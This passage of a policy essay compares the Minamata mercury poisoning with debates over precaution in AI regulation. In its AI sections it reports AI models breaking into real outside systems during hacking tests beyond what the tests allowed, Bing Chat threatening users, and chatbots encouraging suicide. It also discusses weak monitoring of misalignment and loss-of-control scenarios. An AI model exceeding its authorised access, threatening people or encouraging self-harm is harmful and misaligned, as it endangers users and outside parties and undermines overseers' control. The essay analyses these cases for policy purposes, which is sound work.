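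Applications rose sharply after the Kumamoto District Court ordered Chisso to pay compensation in 1973. In 1977 the government replaced the lenient test with criteria that required a combination of signs, so numbness or tingling alone was no longer enough. Although a patient officially needed only a 50 per cent probability of having the disease, in practice the screening committee looked for the full set of symptoms. By 1992 it had recognised only 316 of the 944 people who, by one researcher's count, met the stricter 1977 criteria.

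The authorities had a financial reason to be strict. From 1978 Kumamoto Prefecture issued debt to help Chisso pay the patients, and Japan's Environment Ministry's *Health & Chemicals* confirms that the national government helped finance the company too. Since 1992 the government has also contributed to the medical costs of people with similar symptoms.

In 1985 a high court called for looser criteria for certifying Minamata disease patients. The government convened eight specialists, who met in private for seven hours and declared the existing criteria valid. In 1998 the Japanese Society of Psychiatry and Neurology found them medically invalid. The government kept the criteria even after a 2004 Supreme Court ruling, which the European Environment Agency's chapter describes inconsistently, in one place as declaring them invalid and in another as calling for more relaxed ones.

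The government offered settlements instead. In 1995 and 1996 about 10,000 people accepted 2.6 million yen each from Chisso and gave up their legal claims. A 2009 law provided 2.1 million yen each to people who had at least numbness or tingling and had lived in certain areas for a year or more during a set period. Neither scheme recognised recipients as patients, and the government had drawn the boundaries without investigating how far the poisoning had spread. In September 2023 a ruling by the Osaka District Court again challenged the limits of official relief. The state appealed, and Japan's Ministry of the Environment objected that the court's reasoning was "not science".

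Adnkronos reported 2,284 recognised patients in April 2026, only 11 more than in September 2011. The 2009 law also required the government to assess the effects on residents' health quickly. Seventeen years later, the ministry was planning to begin a survey that would scan the brains of about 1,000 residents born in or before 1975. The ministry will tell participants about any abnormality but not whether they have Minamata disease, and victims' groups have asked it to cancel the survey.

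### Hindsight and false alarms

*Late Lessons* mostly looks back at warnings that proved right. Such a collection can show that most disasters had warnings, but it can't show how often warnings are followed by disasters, which readers would need to know to decide how far to trust warnings in general. The European Environment Agency chose the cases with advice from its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental and occupational health scientists, and it picked authors who had already studied them extensively. Harada had worked on Minamata since 1961 and was exceptionally well informed, but he was hardly neutral, having gone with patients to the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm in 1972.

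The hindsight objection is strongest for the years before 1956. The European Environment Agency's chapter argues that Chisso could have prevented the disease, because scientific papers from the 1920s and 1930s had described the by-product and its danger to workers. Without hindsight, a chemist in 1932 would have had to pick those papers out from everything else written about industrial by-products. The objection is weak for 1957, because the university group and the prefecture's own committee wanted to apply the Act on the evidence they had at the time.

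Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts on regulation to find out how common false alarms are. They found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner used this work in the 2013 volume, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, to answer critics who expect precaution to produce many needless rules. Only four of the 88 cases proved to be false alarms. Irish Environment lists them as the American response to swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight, a disease of maize. In about 30 cases the risk was real. In the rest, either the science was still unsettled or there was a problem with how people had defined the risk.

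The study is good evidence that critics of regulation too readily dismiss risks as false alarms. It does not show how often precautionary measures are false alarms, because its 88 cases are alleged false alarms rather than a sample of such measures. Even within the list, 4 out of 88 understates the share of false alarms, which is about 12 per cent if one counts only the four false alarms and the 30 or so real risks. A false alarm can also be hard to confirm, since a successful ban removes the exposure that researchers would need to study. The data therefore do not fully support the chapter's conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced".

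Minamata also had a disputed alarm. In a large survey that began in 1971, Kumamoto University researchers found people with signs of the disease in Ariake, an area they had chosen for comparison because its exposure was low. The news got out before the survey was finished, and the public feared a "third Minamata disease", after Minamata and Niigata. People stopped buying Ariake fish, fishermen protested, and a doctor from another university concluded that the residents did not have the disease. The research ended with a third of the programme undone. According to the European Environment Agency's chapter, the result is still plausible because Ariake fishermen often worked in the Shiranui Sea. The alarm hurt the fishermen whether or not it was false, and it is listed in the chapter as one reason for the stricter criteria of 1977.

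### The cost of excessive precaution

The European Environment Agency acknowledged in 2001 that too much precaution can deprive society of innovations and lines of research. In 2013 it responded to this concern by arguing that if research later clears something a government has restricted, the government can lift the restriction and society has lost only time, whereas if the government waits and the danger proves real, the damage may be permanent. The agency therefore considers more false alarms well worth accepting. It also argues that restrictions can encourage innovation by opening the market to alternatives.

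The risk of irreversible harm, such as the brain damage at Minamata, is a strong reason for precaution. This reason is less decisive when the delayed product would save lives, because the deaths of people waiting for a medicine are also irreversible. The argument also assumes that someone will do the research and that the government will then lift the restriction, but neither is certain.

The European Environment Agency is not always fair to its critics. Its paper *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to vested interests worried about short-term costs and to scientists too attached to conventional standards of evidence. That describes Chisso and its allies well enough, but a person with no stake in the outcome can still ask who will pay for a precaution. At Minamata, a ban on the fish without compensation would have cost the fishing families it was meant to protect their income.

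### A harm that officials already knew about

The European Environment Agency's definitions raise a different problem. The agency calls action against known risks "prevention", action under uncertainty "precautionary prevention", and action against surprises "precaution". By 1957 officials knew that the fish were poisoning people, so under these definitions a ban would have been prevention. Their failure to impose one therefore shows little about what governments should do when they cannot tell whether a danger exists.

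This seems right about the fish but only partly right about the discharge, because an order to stop it in 1957 would have been made while the source was still in doubt. By the end of 1959 much less doubt remained. The closest to a purely precautionary choice came in 1952, before anyone had reported the disease, when the prefecture could have followed its inspector's suggestion and analysed the factory's waste water. That would have been a cheap test, prompted by damage to a fishery, and it would not have required closing a plant. The early evidence from Minamata therefore supports investigating vague warnings much more clearly than it supports banning things because of them.

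Another objection is that a more precautionary rule might not have changed the outcome. The European Environment Agency concedes that appeals to precaution are unlikely to succeed where a government will not act even on demonstrated cause and effect. Japanese authorities did sometimes act on weaker evidence. In 1958, Tokyo's metropolitan government halted production at a paper factory after its waste damaged a fishery in the city. Officials in Kumamoto had evidence of dead and paralysed people as well as a ruined fishery. Permission to act on weaker evidence would have made little difference there unless the law had also required officials to act.

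## For and against using Minamata in arguments about AI

Hardly anyone has applied Minamata or the *Late Lessons* volumes to AI. Writers who compare AI with older industrial hazards usually choose better-known ones. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* mainly uses PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals whose health effects DuPont kept quiet about, and mentions that others have compared AI to asbestos and the weedkiller Roundup. An opinion article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) applies to AI the 1998 Wingspread declaration, which puts the burden of proof on people who want to do something risky. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a more detailed case, mainly from tobacco and fossil fuels. Minamata is a useful check on such arguments because the record of what the company and the officials knew is unusually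 complete.

### Acting before the science is settled

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on an AI risk, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm occurs.

Casper and colleagues think that whether to wait for more evidence depends on the kind of rule. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by making them register models, assess risks and report incidents. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They accept that a poor understanding of a risk can be a reason to postpone substantive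 rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. California has moved in roughly this direction. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill, and insisted that policy rest on empirical evidence. The next year he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

The Minamata case supports Casper and colleagues on process rules, because a routine duty to analyse waste water might have revealed the mercury in 1952. It also suggests that they concede slightly too much on substantive rules. A ban on selling the bay's fish would have been a substantive rule, and the evidence justified it in 1957 even though nobody knew what the poison was.

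A recent AI incident has a similar structure. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations. Working out why a model behaves like this can take months, and the answer is often disputed. After other incidents in which Claude broke into outsiders' systems during tests, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cause was a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The institute no longer connects its hacking tests to the internet by default, which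 reduces the danger whichever explanation is right.

This was an easy precaution because a test usually doesn't need the internet. Disconnecting AI systems in ordinary use would be a much greater sacrifice, since much of what people want from them requires a connection.

### Evidence inside the companies

Chisso had the result from cat 400 and kept it secret. AI companies also hold most of the evidence about their own systems. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Casper and colleagues complain that the company patched the problem but never published a report on what went wrong.

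Anthropic is a harder case, because it publishes long reports on the risks of its models and lets outsiders review them. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research (METR 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was not enough to establish it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

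Anthropic's next report, in August, also covered misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the company was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

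A third dispute concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August the company told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was therefore accurate but misleading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

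Readers can't check much of this themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whom Brinsa quotes, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a better excuse than any Chisso had, because if the danger is that AI development moves too fast, publishing ways to speed it up could make it worse.

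Companies still have a reason to keep the details from competitors, but it doesn't justify keeping them from a regulator. Casper and colleagues propose giving the authorities companies' full safety documents and giving the public a redacted version.

Outside scrutiny can also turn up things a company has missed without trying to hide them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic noticed only in August, while assembling records for METR, that the scan had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

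All of this depended on Anthropic's consent. It could decline METR's requests and had the right to veto the October review, though it redacted nothing from it. The law requires less. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the European Union required AI developers to report serious incidents, and only the EU and China protected whistleblowers. California has since done both in SB 53, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

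A protection of this kind might have helped Hosokawa publish his cat experiments. But SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage, so a poisoning that builds up one household at a time, as Minamata's did, might not qualify. Disclosure also achieves little if nobody uses it, as happened with Chisso's 1952 statement about mercury.

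### Demands for proof as a way to delay

Casper and colleagues argue that calls for more evidence often serve to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess which are about AI. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. They also object that 5 of the 17 people who wrote an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

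The undisclosed ties are a fair complaint, but the quotations are weaker evidence. People who sincerely think the evidence is thin will sound much like people who are stalling. Chisso looks dishonest because it kept the result from cat 400 secret. To show the same about an AI company, a critic would need to know what it had found privately, so this argument depends heavily on disclosure.

Such findings can come out in court. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) mentions a March 2026 trial over whether social media companies had designed addictive products. Experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against the companies was too weak. That may have been an honest reading of the research, but one would expect the same defence even if it were not.

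### Companies that publicise the danger

Chisso denied that its waste was harmful, and tobacco companies denied that smoking was, whereas several AI companies say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" that month. It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

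Kayser-Bril thinks warnings of this kind are a strategy. He argues that by talking about the end of civilisation, companies make discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms look small, and present themselves as the only people who can control the technology. He points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 observed one. AI Frontiers also doubts that company leaders stress the risks purely out of altruism. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed leading AI companies' public safety statements and concluded that the way these companies present safety strengthens their legitimacy.

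A desire to distract could explain why a company would talk about extinction in general terms, but not why it would admit to a fault in the safeguards on products it is selling now. Even a self-serving warning may be true. A more serious worry is that companies choose which warnings to publish, as the "factor of 2" statement illustrates.

A better test of a company's sincerity is whether it gives anything up because of its own warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and six weeks matters in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

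AI companies have sometimes acted on early warnings without being forced to, whereas Chisso did nothing comparable after cat 400.

They may not do enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Voluntary commitments can also lapse. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has abandoned an earlier promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give adequate assurances about risk, a change that Amodei defends as necessary for flexibility. Ethics Unwrapped says the assurances American companies gave the Biden administration in 2023 have "largely melted away".

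Chisso's treatment plant shows that a visible safety measure may not deal with the hazard. Outsiders will struggle to judge what Anthropic gained from its six weeks unless someone independent can compare its security and alignment before and after.

### Victims, a single plant and the benefits of AI

Few fears about AI are as well defined as the harm at Minamata, where the known patients had eaten fish from one bay beside one large factory. Even *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* concedes that the number of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, while AI models keep increasing in number and a small change to one can alter how safe it is. Restricting a system that produces text also raises questions of free expression that don't arise with industrial waste.

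*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a related objection. It argues that the risk frameworks behind current AI rules, such as the EU's AI Act, developed out of the precautionary principle and suit older systems that analyse large data sets. These frameworks sort applications by expected risk, which is difficult for a language model that people can use for almost anything. The institute also warns that precaution can distort priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation, and it would rather regulate specific applications case by case. In 2025 the European Commission dropped one of the proposals the paper criticises, the AI Liability Directive.

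This objection is strong against a general halt but weak against anything like the fishing ban, which would have covered only fish from the bay. Such a ban is close to the case-based regulation that AEI recommends.

The benefits of AI are another reason for narrow measures. Chisso's products had benefits too, but making plastics did not require discharging mercury into the sea. AI's benefits may be harder to separate from its dangers. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful both to people who fix them and to people who exploit them.

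### Chatbots and suicide

Some AI harms already have identified victims. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future complains that chatbots still encourage suicide and trigger psychotic episodes, although companies have had every incentive to prevent this. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself.

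When a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, the source is a particular product from a known company, and the route is the conversation. Investigators often have a transcript, whereas Kitamura's team at Minamata had to ask families what they remembered eating. The mechanism is less clear, because developers train their models not to encourage self-harm and can't fully explain why the models sometimes do it anyway.

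A transcript cannot provide a comparison like Kitamura's between affected and unaffected households. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, so a high suicide rate among heavy users would not show that the chatbot had made things worse. Suicide is also far more common than Minamata disease was. The world rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, so 100 million users would include roughly 9,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. A transcript may therefore be powerful evidence about one death without showing whether chatbots raise or lower the total. The companies are in the best position to find out, since they could study how users' conversations change when they change the model.

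A measure as limited as the fishing ban would target dangerous conversations and leave the rest of the product alone. California's SB 243, also from 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Evidence from individual cases seems enough to justify this requirement, because it costs little and does not depend on knowing why the model misbehaves. It could still do harm if companies implement it badly. A chatbot that ends the conversation at the first mention of suicide might leave someone with nobody to talk to.

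### Loss of control

Many researchers worry that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. A few companies are the most likely sources, but very little else resembles the situation in 1957. Nobody has died from such a loss of control, and the mechanism has been studied only through theory and small-scale experiments. There are several proposed routes, including cyberattacks, new weapons and AI that builds its own successors.

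*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states must regulate regardless, because the harm would be irreversible and most experts do not think its probability is zero. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, reply that estimates of this probability are meaningless without past data to calibrate them. The European Environment Agency's comparison of costs and damage doesn't settle the argument, because an enormous damage figure can justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined disaster.

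Waiting for better data is risky because it may not arrive in time. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems may never do anything unmistakably alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous, and that people will get used to each slightly more competent attempt to escape. Casper and colleagues make a similar point with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. They are right that an absence of disasters proves little, but this is equally true of technologies that never cause one, so the point doesn't help a government decide which forecasts to believe. The unauthorised break-ins during testing and METR's estimates of how fast research is accelerating are more informative, because outsiders can in principle check them.

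AI harms have no single route that governments could close, so no measure corresponds exactly to banning the fish at Minamata. The closest measures restrict particular dangers or help governments anticipate them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles that Amodei wants in legislation. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside companies with employee-like access) resemble the wastewater analysis that Kumamoto's inspector suggested in 1952. The other two, a speed limit on self-improving AI and a slower pace at the frontier, would restrict development directly and so need stronger grounds.

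Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Kumamoto Prefecture did not face this risk, because no competitor would have sold the bay's fish if it had banned them. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, in part to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating, and would resume development slowly only if the negotiations failed.
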